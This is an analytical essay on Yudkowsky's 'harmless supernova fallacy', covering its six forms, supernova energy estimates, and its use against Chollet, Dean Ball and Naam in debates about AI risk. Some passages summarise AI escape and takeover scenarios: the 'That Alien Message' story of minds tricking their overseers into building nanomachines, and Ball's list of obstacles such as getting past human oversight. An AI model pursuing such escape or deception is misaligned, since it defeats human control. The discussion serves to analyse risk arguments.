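# The harmless supernova fallacy in arguments about AI danger

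## Where the idea came from and what it says

The harmless supernova fallacy is the error of concluding that something is harmless because it has a reassuring feature, such as a limit on how large it can get, when deadly things share that feature. A river in flood carries a finite amount of water, for instance, but that doesn't make it safe to wade across. The name comes from applying the same reasoning to a supernova, the explosion of a star. A supernova's energy is finite, so the reasoning would imply that it is harmless, yet a typical one shines with millions of times the sun's light for days or weeks, according to Scientific American's *Don’t Panic—At Least, Not about a Nearby Supernova*.

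Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), named the fallacy. He defines it in *Harmless supernova fallacy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, as arguments that would work equally well to show that almost any real physical phenomenon, including a supernova, is harmless, manageable, safe or unimportant. A person also commits the fallacy by granting that something is dangerous but expecting ordinary precautions to be enough because it is "only" a bigger version of something familiar. Yudkowsky sorts these arguments into six forms, which infer that something is safe because it is finite, gradual, uneven, unmagical, precedented or hard to define. The entry does not mention AI, but he wrote it alongside a large body of work on the dangers of AI and has used the idea in that debate.

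### The 2008 essay

Yudkowsky used the supernova years before he named the fallacy, in *That Alien Message*, an essay of 22 May 2008 that is mostly a short story. He wrote it in response to a claim he had occasionally heard, that there is a theoretical limit to how much anyone can deduce about the outside world from a finite amount of sensory data. The claim matters for forecasts about superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Such an AI would still have to learn about the world from cameras, instruments and text. If human scientists already learn most of what can be learned from such data, a much smarter mind would learn little more from it.

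The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 on our scale and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, one star each second. People read each change as a binary digit and collect 4,194,304 bits over about a month and a half. Then the stars stop changing for ten years. The bits encode something like a single frame of video from a universe with different physics. The second frame fits a theory of five-dimensional space that physicists had built from the first. The third supplies information about acceleration, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expected.

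The senders are slow-witted beings in another universe, and the humans conclude that their own world is a simulation running on a computer there. They talk their way onto the senders' internet, solve the equivalent of the protein folding problem and trick someone into mixing the vials that start a line of nanomachines. This takes three days for the senders and half a billion years for the humans. The story puts the humans in the position of an AI and the senders in ours.

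Yudkowsky accepts that the limit exists. He says no one can expect one more bit of data to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and redundant bits add nothing. But since each fully informative bit halves the remaining possibilities, twenty such bits can single out one hypothesis among about a million equally likely ones, and a hundred can single out one among roughly 10^30. A frame in the story holds over four million bits. Even if 99 percent of them were redundant, the remaining 42,000 or so could single out one hypothesis among 2^42,000, a number with more than 12,000 digits.

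So the limit is real, but it lies far above anything the physicists in the story achieve, let alone real ones. Yudkowsky thought that people leap from "this is bounded" to assuming that the bound must be a reasonable size on the scale they are used to. He pointed out that a supernova's power output is also bounded, and advised against "trying to shield yourself from one with a flame-retardant Nomex jumpsuit". Nomex is a heat-resistant fabric used in racing drivers' and firefighters' suits.

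The argument establishes less about AI than the story might suggest. Yudkowsky defines the limit by Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable hypothesis, gives simpler ones more weight, and would need infinite computing power. He said he would bet, though not at very extreme odds, that even a superintelligence would not come close to using its data efficiently. Any machine that could be built would therefore deduce less than the limit allows, and the limit alone does not show how much less. Yudkowsky also held that a superintelligence would learn far more than humans do from the same data. He supported this with the story and a conjecture that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. A contributor to the rationality forum LessWrong examined that conjecture at length in 2023. To answer the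 original claim, though, he needed to show only that the existence of a limit is no evidence that humans are near it, which the arithmetic does show.

### The Arbital page

The name came later, on Arbital, a site that Yudkowsky proposed in 2014 and a small team built. In *Arbital*, the site's page about itself, Andreev (2015) described a platform for crowdsourced, intuitive explanations of mathematics that would one day expand to other subjects. The larger hope was to create a successor to Wikipedia, but this did not succeed. In *What's up with Arbital?* the team explained that it had tried both intuitive explanations and online debate, and that neither had worked. It could not find enough people who would spend the time to write good explanations of mathematics.

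The project ended in 2017. Yudkowsky wrote about 250,000 words for it, mostly related to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Afterwards, users could no longer log in, and pages loaded slowly or not at all. *arbital scrape* presents a copy of the site that a reader made because the original had become too slow to use. In early 2025 the LessWrong team worked with MIRI to move Arbital's public pages, including the one on the fallacy, to LessWrong, and announced the move in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*.

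The date of that page is less certain. Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography lists it as Yudkowsky (2017), *Harmless supernova fallacy*. Yudkowsky quoted from it on 6 December 2017 in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), so it existed by then. Chollet, who created the Keras software library, had argued that an intelligence explosion is impossible. In this hypothesised process, a machine slightly better than humans at solving problems designs a better machine, which designs a still better one, and repeated improvements soon take AI far beyond human intelligence.

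The passage in the reply has "category" where the present page has "class", and it lacks the phrase "reference class tennis", so someone probably revised the page afterwards. Evidence for the page's earliest possible date is indirect. Arbital gave each page a short code, and the supernova page's code comes alphabetically well after one already in use in June 2016. If the site issued codes in that order, Yudkowsky wrote the page between June 2016 and December 2017, which fits the bibliography.

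### The missing premise

In its simplest version the argument runs: X cannot exceed B, so X is harmless. X is some quantity, such as the energy of an explosion or the ability of a mind, and B is its bound, the most it can reach. To get to the conclusion, the speaker also needs a premise about the harm threshold, H, which is the level above which people can no longer survive or manage the thing with the means at hand. Written out in full, the argument is:

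- X ≤ B (the quantity has a bound)
- B < H (the bound lies below the harm threshold)
- Therefore X < H (the quantity stays below the harm threshold)

The conclusion doesn't follow without the middle line. X could be anywhere up to B, and if B is higher than H, part of that range is deadly.

An AA battery delivers about 1.5 volts, and dry skin keeps out any harmful current until the voltage reaches several tens of volts. The battery therefore cannot give anyone a dangerous shock, and an argument from its limited voltage is sound. A European wall socket's voltage is also limited, to about 230 volts, but that is enough to kill people. Every physical quantity has a limit, so having one doesn't show that an object is safe. Safety depends on whether the limit, B, is below the threshold for harm, H.

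H also depends on the equipment and skill available. A flame-retardant suit raises it enough for a firefighter to enter some burning buildings, but no clothing raises it enough for anyone to survive a supernova at close range. A speaker who says "we will just need better protection" is making a claim about how far H can rise, which requires its own evidence.

Refuting the middle premise does not prove danger, however. A car with a top speed of 200 kilometres an hour might only ever be driven in town at 30. Similarly, if B is above H, X might cross the threshold or stay well below it, and we need further facts about X to know which.

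The argument has the same missing step when the reassuring feature is something other than a bound. Someone who argues that a thing is harmless because it has some feature, such as gradual growth or a familiar precedent, is assuming that everything with that feature is harmless. A supernova has many of the features that people find comforting and is far from harmless, and one such counterexample is enough to make the assumption false.

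### Refutation by parallel case

Yudkowsky's supernova example uses an old technique, refutation by parallel case. The critic keeps an argument's reasoning but applies it to a subject where everybody knows the right answer. If the premises are still true but the conclusion is absurd, the reasoning is invalid, and it was just as invalid in the original argument. Arbital's list of fallacies has an entry for arguments that fail this test, "Proving too much". Its example is an argument that could just as naturally prove that Bigfoot exists and that Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is inconsistent.

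A failed argument may still have a true conclusion. Earth is safe from supernovas for now because no star close enough to hurt us is about to explode. Someone who calms a worried child by explaining that supernovas have only finite energy is right that the child is safe, but finite energy is not a good reason to think so. Yudkowsky made the general point in MIRI's reply to Chollet, where he wrote that an invalid argument for a true conclusion is still a bad argument, and that a person who wants an accurate belief should add up all the valid support and only the valid support. He held that even if an intelligence explosion is impossible, nobody should accept bad arguments for its impossibility.

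The technique works only if the critic copies the whole argument, including the premises people often leave unstated. A shopkeeper who calls a battery harmless because "it's only a volt and a half" assumes that listeners know how little that is. Replying "A supernova has a finite output too" would not refute the shopkeeper, because the unstated premise is true of batteries and false of supernovas. A critic therefore has to find out what the speaker believes about B and H before making the charge. The charge is justified when the speaker has nothing to say about how B compares with H, or has never considered the comparison.

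### Four older fallacies

On the Arbital page, Yudkowsky says the error is usually a form of a known fallacy, either false dichotomy or the continuum fallacy. For arguments from precedent, he also lists the noncentral fallacy and reference class tennis.

A false dichotomy treats two options as the only ones when there are others. Parents who let their toddler pull the family dog's tail because the dog is not vicious overlook a third possibility, that a good-natured dog can bite when something hurts it. The harmless supernova fallacy assumes that a supernova must be either infinite or harmless, and leaves out the possibility that it is finite and lethal.

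The continuum fallacy is the inference that, because intermediate states connect two states, the two do not differ in any way that matters. No single sip of wine makes a sober driver drunk, but a driver who has finished two bottles is drunk, and the police can take away the keys without identifying the decisive sip. When people apply the fallacy to danger, they overlook the harm threshold. They see no break in the scale and assume that methods that work at the low end will keep working all the way up.

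The noncentral fallacy is judging an unusual member of a category as if it were a typical one. For example, someone might assume that a death cap is good to eat because it is a mushroom, when it can kill people even when cooked. The death cap does belong to the category, but the property people associate with mushrooms, being edible, belongs to the ones they usually encounter.

Reference class tennis is a dispute in which each side picks the group of past cases that favours its own forecast. Suppose a couple are planning a new kitchen. One expects it to be finished on time, because this builder's last five jobs were. The other expects a delay, because most renovations in houses as old as theirs have run late. Both records are accurate, so repeating them doesn't settle the disagreement. The couple would do better to ask what delayed the other renovations, and whether the wiring and walls in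 their own house have the same problems.

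## The six forms of the fallacy

On Arbital, Yudkowsky illustrates each form with an invented speaker who says something reassuring about supernovas and concludes that people could cope with one. At least one speaker has the Sun in mind, although the Sun could never explode this way. According to *Sources*, the reference sheet for a supernova video by the science channel Kurzgesagt, a star must be at least 8 to 10 times as massive as the Sun to do so. A supernova in the Sun's place is still a useful test case, because we know how far away it would be and can work out how much energy would reach us.

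### Bounded

The speaker argues that a supernova can't have infinite energy, since that would violate the laws of physics, so a flame-retardant jumpsuit will be enough protection. The energy is finite, but the speaker also assumes that a jumpsuit can stop any finite amount. This is a false dichotomy between infinite and harmless, because a finite amount of energy can still be far more than a jumpsuit can stop.

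Müller and Sykes (2026), in *Core-collapse supernovae and supernova neutrinos*, put the energy of the matter that a collapsing star throws off at about 10^44 joules. If that energy spreads evenly from the Sun's position, then at the Earth's distance it covers a sphere with a radius of about 1.5 × 10^11 metres:

- Area of the sphere: 4π × (1.5 × 10^11)² ≈ 2.8 × 10^23 square metres
- Energy through each square metre: 10^44 ÷ (2.8 × 10^23) ≈ 3.5 × 10^20 joules

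This energy would arrive as fast-moving gas, which heats whatever it hits. At 10,000 kilometres a second, a typical speed for supernova debris, the gas would take about four hours to get here.

Hursa Šajatović, Flinčec Grgac and Zavec (2022) tested what a firefighter's suit can withstand in *Investigation of Flammability of Protective Clothing System for Firefighters*. They dressed a manikin in flame-resistant overalls and underwear and surrounded it with burning gas jets for four seconds. The burners delivered about 80 kilowatts per square metre, for a total of roughly 3 × 10^5 joules per square metre. Sensor readings indicated that a wearer would have survived with minor burns, leaving aside the unprotected head. But the overalls charred, and the researchers advised anyone in this position to get away from the fire immediately.

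Dividing 3.5 × 10^20 by 3 × 10^5 gives about 10^15, so the supernova delivers about a million billion times as much energy as the test.

A harsher test, ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Evaluation of Flame-Resistant Clothing for Protection Against Fire* (2023), allows exposures of up to 20 seconds at 84 kilowatts per square metre, which still leaves a gap of about fourteen powers of ten. ASTM cautions that the method does not simulate exposure to nuclear explosions. Suits like these give people a few seconds to escape. ISHN's *NFPA 2112 Flame-Resistant Garments for Protection Against Flash Fire* (2017) explains that one American standard for industrial workers requires a three-second exposure and passes a garment if the predicted burns cover no more than half the body.

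Müller and Sykes give a range of 10^43 to 2 × 10^44 joules for the most common type of supernova, so even the weakest of that type would exceed the four-second test by a factor of 10^14.

Light alone would defeat the suit. A normal supernova of another type, Ia, shines at about 10^36 watts at its peak, or 3.5 × 10^12 watts per square metre at our distance. The wearer would receive the whole four-second test dose in less than a tenth of a microsecond.

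### Continuous

Here the speaker argues that temperature is continuous and that nothing becomes "super" hot at any particular point, so to cope with a supernova we would only have to improve the heat-resistant materials we already use, which engineers know how to do. Temperature is indeed continuous, but the speaker commits the continuum fallacy by assuming that a method that works on one part of the scale will work on the rest.

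The space shuttle's heat shield shows how such methods give out. The shuttle's aluminium frame softens above about 175 °C, while re-entry heated parts of the outer surface to around 1,650 °C, as NASA's *Orbiter Thermal Protection System* describes. Engineers covered different areas with different materials. The National Research Council's *Reusable Launch Vehicle* (1995) lists the highest temperature at which each was supposed to last 100 missions, and what goes wrong with it:

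| Material | Rated limit | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Felt blankets | 370 °C | Surface cracks and shrinks |
| Low-temperature tiles | 650 °C | Surface cracks and shrinks |
| Quilted fabric blankets | 815 °C | Fabric and thread turn brittle |
| High-temperature tiles | 1,260 °C | Surface cracks and shrinks |
| Carbon panels | 1,625 °C | Carbon oxidises and wears away |

Felt works at 300 °C and is useless at 1,000 °C, but no single degree in between makes the difference. Even the rated limits didn't mark a sudden change from working to failing. The National Research Council committee judged them too high because materials that reached those temperatures in flight had changed irreversibly. Some had become brittle, and the edges of some tiles had slumped. A blanket could look fine after one mission and still have lost some of its useful life.

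The speaker is right that engineers can often extend protection to higher temperatures. But on the shuttle they did it by switching materials, which had drawbacks. Carbon panels withstand the most heat but also conduct it, so NASA had to put insulation behind them. Apollo capsules, which returned from the Moon much faster than the shuttle returned from orbit, used a shield that burned away in a controlled way and could not be reused.

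At some point there are no more materials to switch to. Cedillos-Barraza, Manara and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the highest melting temperature materials*, used a laser to melt compounds of carbon with tantalum and hafnium, which have the highest melting points known. The most resistant melted at 4,232 kelvin, or about 3,960 °C. A supernova's shock wave heats gas to millions of degrees. No solid exists at that temperature, so no choice of material would make a solid shield work. A melting point is a sharp limit for one solid, but other solids melt at different temperatures, and it doesn't mark a break in the temperature scale itself.

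### Varying

This speaker argues that a supernova would make the solar system hotter near the centre than further out, so we should stay on a part of the Earth further from the Sun.

Exposure falls with the square of the distance. But the Earth is about 12,700 kilometres across and 150 million kilometres from the Sun, so moving one Earth diameter further away would reduce exposure by only about 0.02 percent. At Neptune, thirty times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, exposure would be 900 times lower, which still removes only about three of the fifteen powers of ten.

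The far side of the Earth would be shielded from the direct light but not from neutrinos, which hardly interact with matter and pass straight through the planet. They carry away about 99 percent of a collapsing star's energy, around 3 × 10^46 joules. In *Lethal Neutrinos*, the cartoonist Randall Munroe calculated that they would deliver a fatal dose of radiation at up to about 2.3 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. By his figures, a person on Earth would receive about 21 sieverts, and 4 is enough to kill. He adds that anyone that close would probably be inside the star's outer layers before it exploded.

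There are places where people could survive a supernova, but they are very far away. Thomas and Yelland (2023), in *Terrestrial Effects of Nearby Supernovae*, modelled how the fast particles from an explosion would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from the Sun's ultraviolet light:

- At 20 parsecs, or 65 light years, the Earth would lose about 62 percent of its ozone.
- At 50 parsecs it would lose about 17 percent.
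- At 100 parsecs it would lose about 2 percent, too little to have noticeable effects.

They concluded that the lethal distance is at least 20 parsecs, rather than the 8 to 10 astronomers usually quote. At its present speed of about 17 kilometres a second, Voyager 1 would take more than a million years to travel 20 parsecs.

A supernova's temperature does vary from place to place, but the speaker wrongly assumes that somewhere within reach is cool enough to survive. Yudkowsky doesn't match this form to an older fallacy. It comes closest to a false dichotomy, in which a supernova must be either equally hot everywhere or survivable somewhere nearby.

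### Mundane

The next speaker, correcting a supposed mistake by people outside astronomy, argues that we have nothing to fear because no supernova is hot enough to burn a hole in time. Nobody disputes the physics. The argument relies on a false dichotomy between things with godlike powers and things that can't hurt us. It leaves out everything that kills people by ordinary means, such as bears, which are dangerous even though they can't fly or walk through walls.

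Yudkowsky also calls this form "straw superpower", which points to a second fault. The speaker attributes an absurd belief to the people who are worried, then refutes that belief instead of the reason they gave. The calculations above use only the energy of moving gas, the brightness of a star and the area of a sphere, so none of them depends on a supernova doing anything strange.

About a trillion neutrinos from the Sun pass through your hand every second, and Munroe says that on average only one hits an atom anywhere in your body every few years. Neutrinos from a supernova are no more magical than these, but they are dangerous because so many arrive together.

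### Precedented

This speaker argues that we have had supernovas for a while, because thermonuclear weapons already produce "super" amounts of heat by fusing light elements. Society has regulated those weapons and kept them away from terrorists, the speaker says, so it should be able to do the same with supernovas.

Hydrogen bombs and supernovas both explode through a runaway process and do harm through heat and radiation. One kind of supernova even gets its energy from fusion. It happens when a white dwarf, the dense remnant of a star like the Sun, takes on so much matter from a companion star that it ignites. Scientific American compares this to a thermonuclear bomb with the mass of a star.

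The comparison is less accurate for the more common kind of supernova, in which a massive star's core collapses. *Massive Computation for Understanding Core-Collapse Supernova Explosions* (2016) calls these "gravity bombs" because their energy comes from the collapse. This hardly matters to the argument, since Burrows calculates in *The Mechanism of Core-Collapse Supernova Explosions* that fusion-driven supernovas release about the same 10^44 joules.

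Hydrogen bombs are controllable because of features they don't share with supernovae. Governments can limit the bombs because building one takes scarce materials, such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and large facilities that inspectors can look for. A bomb also has an owner, whom other states can threaten or bargain with, and it goes off only if someone decides to use it. A star needs no supplier, has no owner and explodes without anyone's decision, so treaties and guards can't prevent a supernova.

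Protection against a bomb's blast wouldn't work against a supernova either. A one-megaton bomb releases about 4 × 10^15 joules, so it would take about 10^28 of them to equal a supernova. Munroe finds that a supernova at the Sun's distance would be a billion times brighter than a hydrogen bomb going off against your eyeball.

The speaker commits the noncentral fallacy by treating a supernova like the bombs that are more familiar members of its class, and the continuum fallacy by expecting the same strategies to work at every level of heat. The choice of class can also lead to reference class tennis, because an opponent could just as accurately classify supernovas as exploding stars, which no one has ever controlled.

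### Undefinable

The last speaker asks what "heat" really is, since someone from Greenland might call 295 kelvin (22 °C) warm while someone from the equator might call it cool. The speaker then asks exactly when a sun becomes a supernova, and concludes that because the idea seems ill-defined, there is nothing to worry about.

People do disagree about what counts as hot, but the speaker wrongly assumes that a thing can't be dangerous until we have defined it exactly. Yudkowsky replies that a very hot ordinary fire can harm people who are having trouble defining "very" and "hot".

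People can also measure the danger of heat by the burns it causes, without first agreeing on what "hot" means. ASTM puts the start of burn injury at the point where skin tissue rises above 44 °C, which is the same for a Greenlander as for someone from the equator.

The boundary between a shining star and a supernova is sharp. According to Müller and Sykes, the core of a massive star contracts until it begins a runaway collapse that takes a few hundred milliseconds. Yudkowsky mentions this sharp boundary but says it isn't why the argument fails. If stars brightened into supernovas over a thousand years, with no identifiable first moment, the planets around them would still burn.

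This form is a version of the continuum fallacy. It also resembles Loki's wager, the insistence that people can't discuss a concept they can't define. Logically Fallacious' *Loki's Wager* retells the story, in which the Norse god Loki owes some dwarves his head but won't let them take any of his neck. The dwarves can't collect because no one can say where the neck ends and the head begins.

### Which forms are the same error

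The bounded and mundane forms are the same error. In both, the speaker names an extreme that nothing could reach, shows that a supernova falls short of it, and treats everything short of it as safe. The extreme is infinite energy in the bounded form and control over time in the mundane form. Infinite energy is also a kind of magic, since, as the speaker in the bounded form admits, it would violate the laws of physics.

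The continuous and undefinable forms are also closely related. Fallacy Files' *The Fallacy of the Heap* gives two versions of the continuum fallacy, both starting from a series of insignificant changes between A and Z with no natural place to draw a line. One version concludes that A and Z don't really differ, which is how the continuous speaker reasons about extreme and ordinary heat. The other concludes that A doesn't exist, which is close to what the undefinable speaker suggests about supernovas. The remark about Greenland is a separate mistake, because people would still have different standards of warmth if temperature came in steps.

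Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* describes an error that is easy to confuse with the undefinable form, which is to reason that because nobody can predict a situation, it will be fine. That error starts from ignorance of the facts, while the undefinable form starts from vague words. The two are different because people can predict things they can't define, as when a cook who can't define "hot" knows that a hot stove will burn a bare hand.

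Varying is a distinct form because it depends on a different quantity. The bounded argument requires the greatest possible exposure to be below the harm threshold, while the varying argument requires only the lowest exposure within reach to be below it. A high maximum therefore doesn't refute the varying argument. A critic has to show that people couldn't reach a refuge in time.

The precedented form overlaps with the continuous form when the speaker treats a supernova as just a bigger bomb. Otherwise it is the most distinct of the six, because it appeals to a record of people successfully controlling something dangerous. Pointing out that supernovas are deadly doesn't address that record, so a critic also has to find out why the controls worked on bombs and whether the same reasons apply to supernovas.

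## How it has been used against reassuring arguments about AI

Few people use the name "harmless supernova fallacy". The only prominent use outside Arbital is Yudkowsky's 2017 reply to François Chollet, in which he makes the charge four times. A reader of Arbital's page complained that it quotes no real person arguing this way, and called the fallacy a collection of older ones that doesn't need a new name. People do argue this way about AI, but seldom as bluntly as Yudkowsky's invented speakers, and most of their critics describe the error without using the name.

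### Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion

Chollet argues in "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" that intelligence depends on its situation. A human brain is specialised for being human, he says, and a newborn's brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up outside human culture never acquire language. He concludes that improving an AI's "brain" alone won't make it arbitrarily intelligent, just as speeding up the conveyor belt won't raise a factory's output.

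Chollet also argues that most human problem-solving ability lies outside our heads, in books, computers, mathematics and science. Civilisation uses these tools to make better ones, so a self-improving loop has long been running. He thinks no single AI will build one that surpasses itself, just as no single person could build an AI that surpasses humans.

Finally, he says that when one part of a system improves, other parts hold it back. As knowledge grows, for example, researchers take longer to train and work in narrower fields. Physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous half-century. He expects AI to progress in the same roughly linear way.

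In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky says he is only testing whether Chollet's arguments are valid, not making the whole case for an intelligence explosion. Chollet was arguing that AI won't improve explosively, not that it is harmless. The relevant quantity in their exchange is therefore how fast AI improves, and the threshold is the speed at which people could no longer keep up.

### The four charges

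Yudkowsky first alleges the fallacy in response to Chollet's claim that a mind needs a suitable body, environment and upbringing. He agrees that every learner needs some experience, but says this doesn't show that it needs a lot, or enough to slow AI down much, and he calls the inference "bounded, therefore harmless". He asks why it would matter if an AI took three days to learn to use an octopus's body.

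To show how little experience a general learner can need, he uses Laplace's rule of succession, which predicts coin flips without assuming anything about how biased the coin is. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives:

- Chance of heads on the next flip = (M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

Before any flips, the rule gives heads a probability of one half. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives 151/227, or about two thirds. If a coin lands heads 73 percent of the time, the rule will usually be within a few percentage points of that after a couple of hundred flips. It works equally well on a coin that lands heads 7 percent of the time, whereas a method that always predicts 73 percent works only on the first kind of coin.

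The example is also relevant to Chollet's argument that the "no free lunch" theorem shows general intelligence doesn't exist. Under the theorem, no problem-solving method beats random chance when averaged across all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson considered the theorem trivial and no guide to the limits of AI. The average includes worlds where a thousand heads in a row are no evidence about the next flip. In our world, patterns tend to continue, so a method that learns them has an advantage.

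The charge is fair here, because the octopus and the isolated children show only that minds need certain inputs, not how much of them or for how long. But Yudkowsky's main evidence that learning can be fast, the program AlphaGo Zero, has a weakness too. AlphaGo Zero taught itself in three days to play Go far better than any human. It could play millions of games against itself in that time because a computer can simulate Go perfectly. Nobody can simulate a new drug's effects on the body that well, so an AI developing drugs would have to wait for experiments.

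Yudkowsky next accuses Chollet of the fallacy in the form "precedented, therefore harmless". Chollet had claimed that better brains won't change civilisation's self-improving loop any more than earlier technologies did. Yudkowsky's only answer at that point is to quote Arbital's passage about supernovas and hydrogen bombs. Putting AI in the same category as writing or computers doesn't show that it will have similar effects. But Chollet did give a reason to expect similar effects: "Our brains themselves were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process." If that is true, better brains would make little difference, and earlier technologies are a good guide to what AI will do.

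Yudkowsky disputes that premise separately. He imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster, and who can use computers but can't do new physics or biology experiments. They would have to wait for their computers, so he guesses that progress might be only 50 times faster. The result depends on how much of the work is thinking. In a simple model where researchers alternate between thinking and waiting, and only the thinking gets a thousand times faster, the figures are:

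| Share of time spent thinking | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 98 percent | About 48 times |
| 80 percent | About 5 times |
| 50 percent | About 2 times |

Yudkowsky's guess can therefore be right only if researchers spend nearly all their time thinking or find ways to wait less. He expected them to run smaller experiments that finish sooner. But he didn't measure how much time they spend thinking and how much they spend waiting, and calling Chollet's argument a fallacy doesn't settle the question.

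The precedented charge comes up again when Chollet lists existing self-improving systems. Robots help make better robots, empires use their armies to conquer more territory, and investors earn money on their earnings. Yudkowsky replies that Chollet is counting any process with a positive feedback loop as self-improvement, and that such loops run at very different speeds. A nuclear bomb also has a positive feedback loop, since each atom that splits releases neutrons that split others.

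A nuclear bomb is a good counterexample to the idea that feedback loops are generally harmless. It even fits Chollet's claim that self-improving systems tend to follow a straight line or an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. The explosion blows the fuel apart and stops the reaction within about a millionth of a second, but by then the bomb has released enough energy to destroy a city.

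The last charge concerns bottlenecks. Yudkowsky accepts that even the smartest mind can't expand faster than light and would eventually run out of atoms and usable energy, but he says that concluding from this that there is no reason to worry would be the bounded form of the fallacy. He is right, but Chollet claimed instead that bottlenecks would arise early enough to keep progress roughly linear. This is an empirical claim about where the limit lies, and if it is true, it rules out an explosion.

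### Whether bottlenecks would hold AI back early

Yudkowsky answers the empirical claim by pointing out that people often find ways around bottlenecks, which is why the world economy kept growing instead of running out of wheat in the year 1200. Its growth has been exponential, contrary to Chollet's claim that self-improving systems can't grow that way in practice. But exponential growth can be slow enough for people to adapt. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year takes about 23 years to double.

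Yudkowsky broadly agrees with Chollet that recent scientific progress has been linear, but he blames human bureaucracies and doesn't expect a single unified AI to have that problem. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who agreed with parts of Chollet's essay, thinks scientific progress has been accelerating because scientists use their results to make further discoveries. For instance, computer simulations help physicists, and quantum physics helps engineers build computers.

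Yudkowsky also applies Chollet's arguments to chimpanzees. Chollet says that a brain with smarter parts has more trouble coordinating them, and that an individual's environment limits its intelligence. Both claims would have been equally true of our ape ancestors, yet humans became much smarter than chimpanzees. This is another refutation by parallel case. It shows that these obstacles didn't stop progress at the chimpanzee level, but they could still stop it slightly above the human level.

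Some human bottlenecks might not affect machines. Every person has to learn from scratch, whereas what one program has learned can be copied to another. People also pool their thinking slowly, through speech and writing. Yudkowsky cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who were led by four chess masters and coordinated their moves in an online forum. Their numbers evidently didn't make up for Kasparov's better brain. Kasparov had learned from generations of earlier players, though, so the game doesn't show that a strong mind can do without civilisation.

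AI progress since 2017 has weakened Chollet's case. He described the AI of that time as "hyper specialized in extremely narrow tasks", but by late 2026 a single model could write software, prove new theorems and work on problems in many sciences. Chollet called his ARC-AGI-1 test the most basic possible assessment of the ability to handle unfamiliar problems (quoted on Simon Willison's weblog), and AI systems have since passed it. AI also does a growing share of the research at the companies that build it, but people still do some of it, so we don't yet know how fast AI would improve without them.

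### Dean Ball and the limits of superintelligence

In his early 2026 essay *2023*, subtitled "Or, Why I am Not a Doomer", former White House staffer Dean Ball accepts more than Chollet does. He expects people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, probably within a decade, but doubts that even a hostile superintelligence could kill or enslave humanity.

Ball begins by saying that many people in AI safety assume a superintelligence could "do anything". He argues that intelligence can't replace knowledge. He doubts that a child with an IQ of 1,000, raised by Aristotle, would have invented all of modern science. Much knowledge comes only from experiments, which take time and money. Some knowledge isn't on the internet, such as what TSMC's employees collectively know about making chips.

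Ball also argues that some things are impossible to predict, even with unlimited intelligence. He imagines a dry planet that is about to get rain, and asks exactly where its rivers and lakes will be in 50 years. He thinks nobody could find out faster than by waiting. The scientist Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility.

A critic on LessWrong replied that AI doesn't need to be all-powerful or all-knowing to wipe us out, only more capable than we are. The reply doesn't name the harmless supernova fallacy, but its objection matches the form Yudkowsky calls "mundane" or "straw superpower". A reader's comment under Ball's essay argues more precisely that predicting every river on a planet is far harder than doing all the work in today's economy, which humans already do. The reader adds that the AI takeover in *AI 2027*, a well-known fictional scenario, relies on ordinary politics,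 factory-building and bioweapons.

The objection succeeds against part of the essay. Ball is right that "intelligence is neither omniscience nor omnipotence," but no human conqueror was omniscient or omnipotent either. However, the extreme claims he was answering did come from Yudkowsky, who conjectured about the falling apple and suggested that a superintelligence could quickly develop molecular machines and use them to take over the world. Refuting those claims would weaken Yudkowsky's scenarios without ruling out slower ones.

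Other LessWrong commenters defended Ball. One said that his real claim is about how much even a superintelligence could do in practice, and that the question is whether the things that could cause extinction are too difficult. Another pointed out that he calls extinction "highly unlikely", not impossible, and the critic corrected a comment that had said otherwise.

Ball says a takeover would require an AI to raise capital, deal with unpredictable systems, obtain knowledge that people deliberately hide and get past human oversight. He bases his confidence on the combination of these obstacles, so the defence is right that he is arguing AI's abilities will stay below the harm threshold. His argument may still be wrong, because the obstacles aren't fixed. AI products already earn money, and people already use AI to make predictions about complex systems, as one commenter noted.

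Ball and the reader who commented under his essay disagree mainly about how much work AI will be able to do. The reader grants that a takeover is unlikely if AI can't do every economically important task, because AI would still need people to keep its machines running. Ball doubts that AI will replace most human labour. Evidence about which jobs AI can do, including building the machines that make advanced chips, would help settle their disagreement.

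Ball does not conclude that AI is harmless either. He thinks some malicious uses could be catastrophic, and in an interview with Wiblin he called AI-assisted bioweapon research "a real threat model, obviously". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #161 Part 2*, disagrees with him about intelligence but credits him with giving real reasons. Mowshowitz says Ball does not make the mistake of listing things a superintelligence couldn't do and concluding that "superintelligent AI won't be that different from AI now", which is the bounded form of the fallacy, though Mowshowitz does not name it.

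### Other examples

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern quotes and criticises a mathematical argument from limits by the technologist Ramez Naam. Naam argued that the difficulty of designing a mind probably rises faster than the mind's intelligence. If difficulty rises with the square of intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design a mind only √2, or about 1.41, times as intelligent as they are. Naam concluded that the new mind would be only about 70 percent as intelligent as the AI that designed it, since 1.41 is about 70 percent of 2.

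But makers with an intelligence of 1 have just built an AI with an intelligence of 2, so they can already build something smarter than themselves. A follow-up model that Naam published starts from that assumption. If each AI designs the next with the same amount of time and computing power, the model gives:

- First AI: 2
- Second AI: 2 × √2 ≈ 2.83
- Third AI: 2 × √2.83 ≈ 3.36
- Eventual limit: 4

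In Naam's model, the improvements shrink and there is no runaway growth, as he said. The limit is still four times the ability of the whole team that built the first AI. The model supports Naam's argument against a sudden explosion, but anyone who used it to argue that AI would be harmless would also have to show that four times the team's ability is safe.

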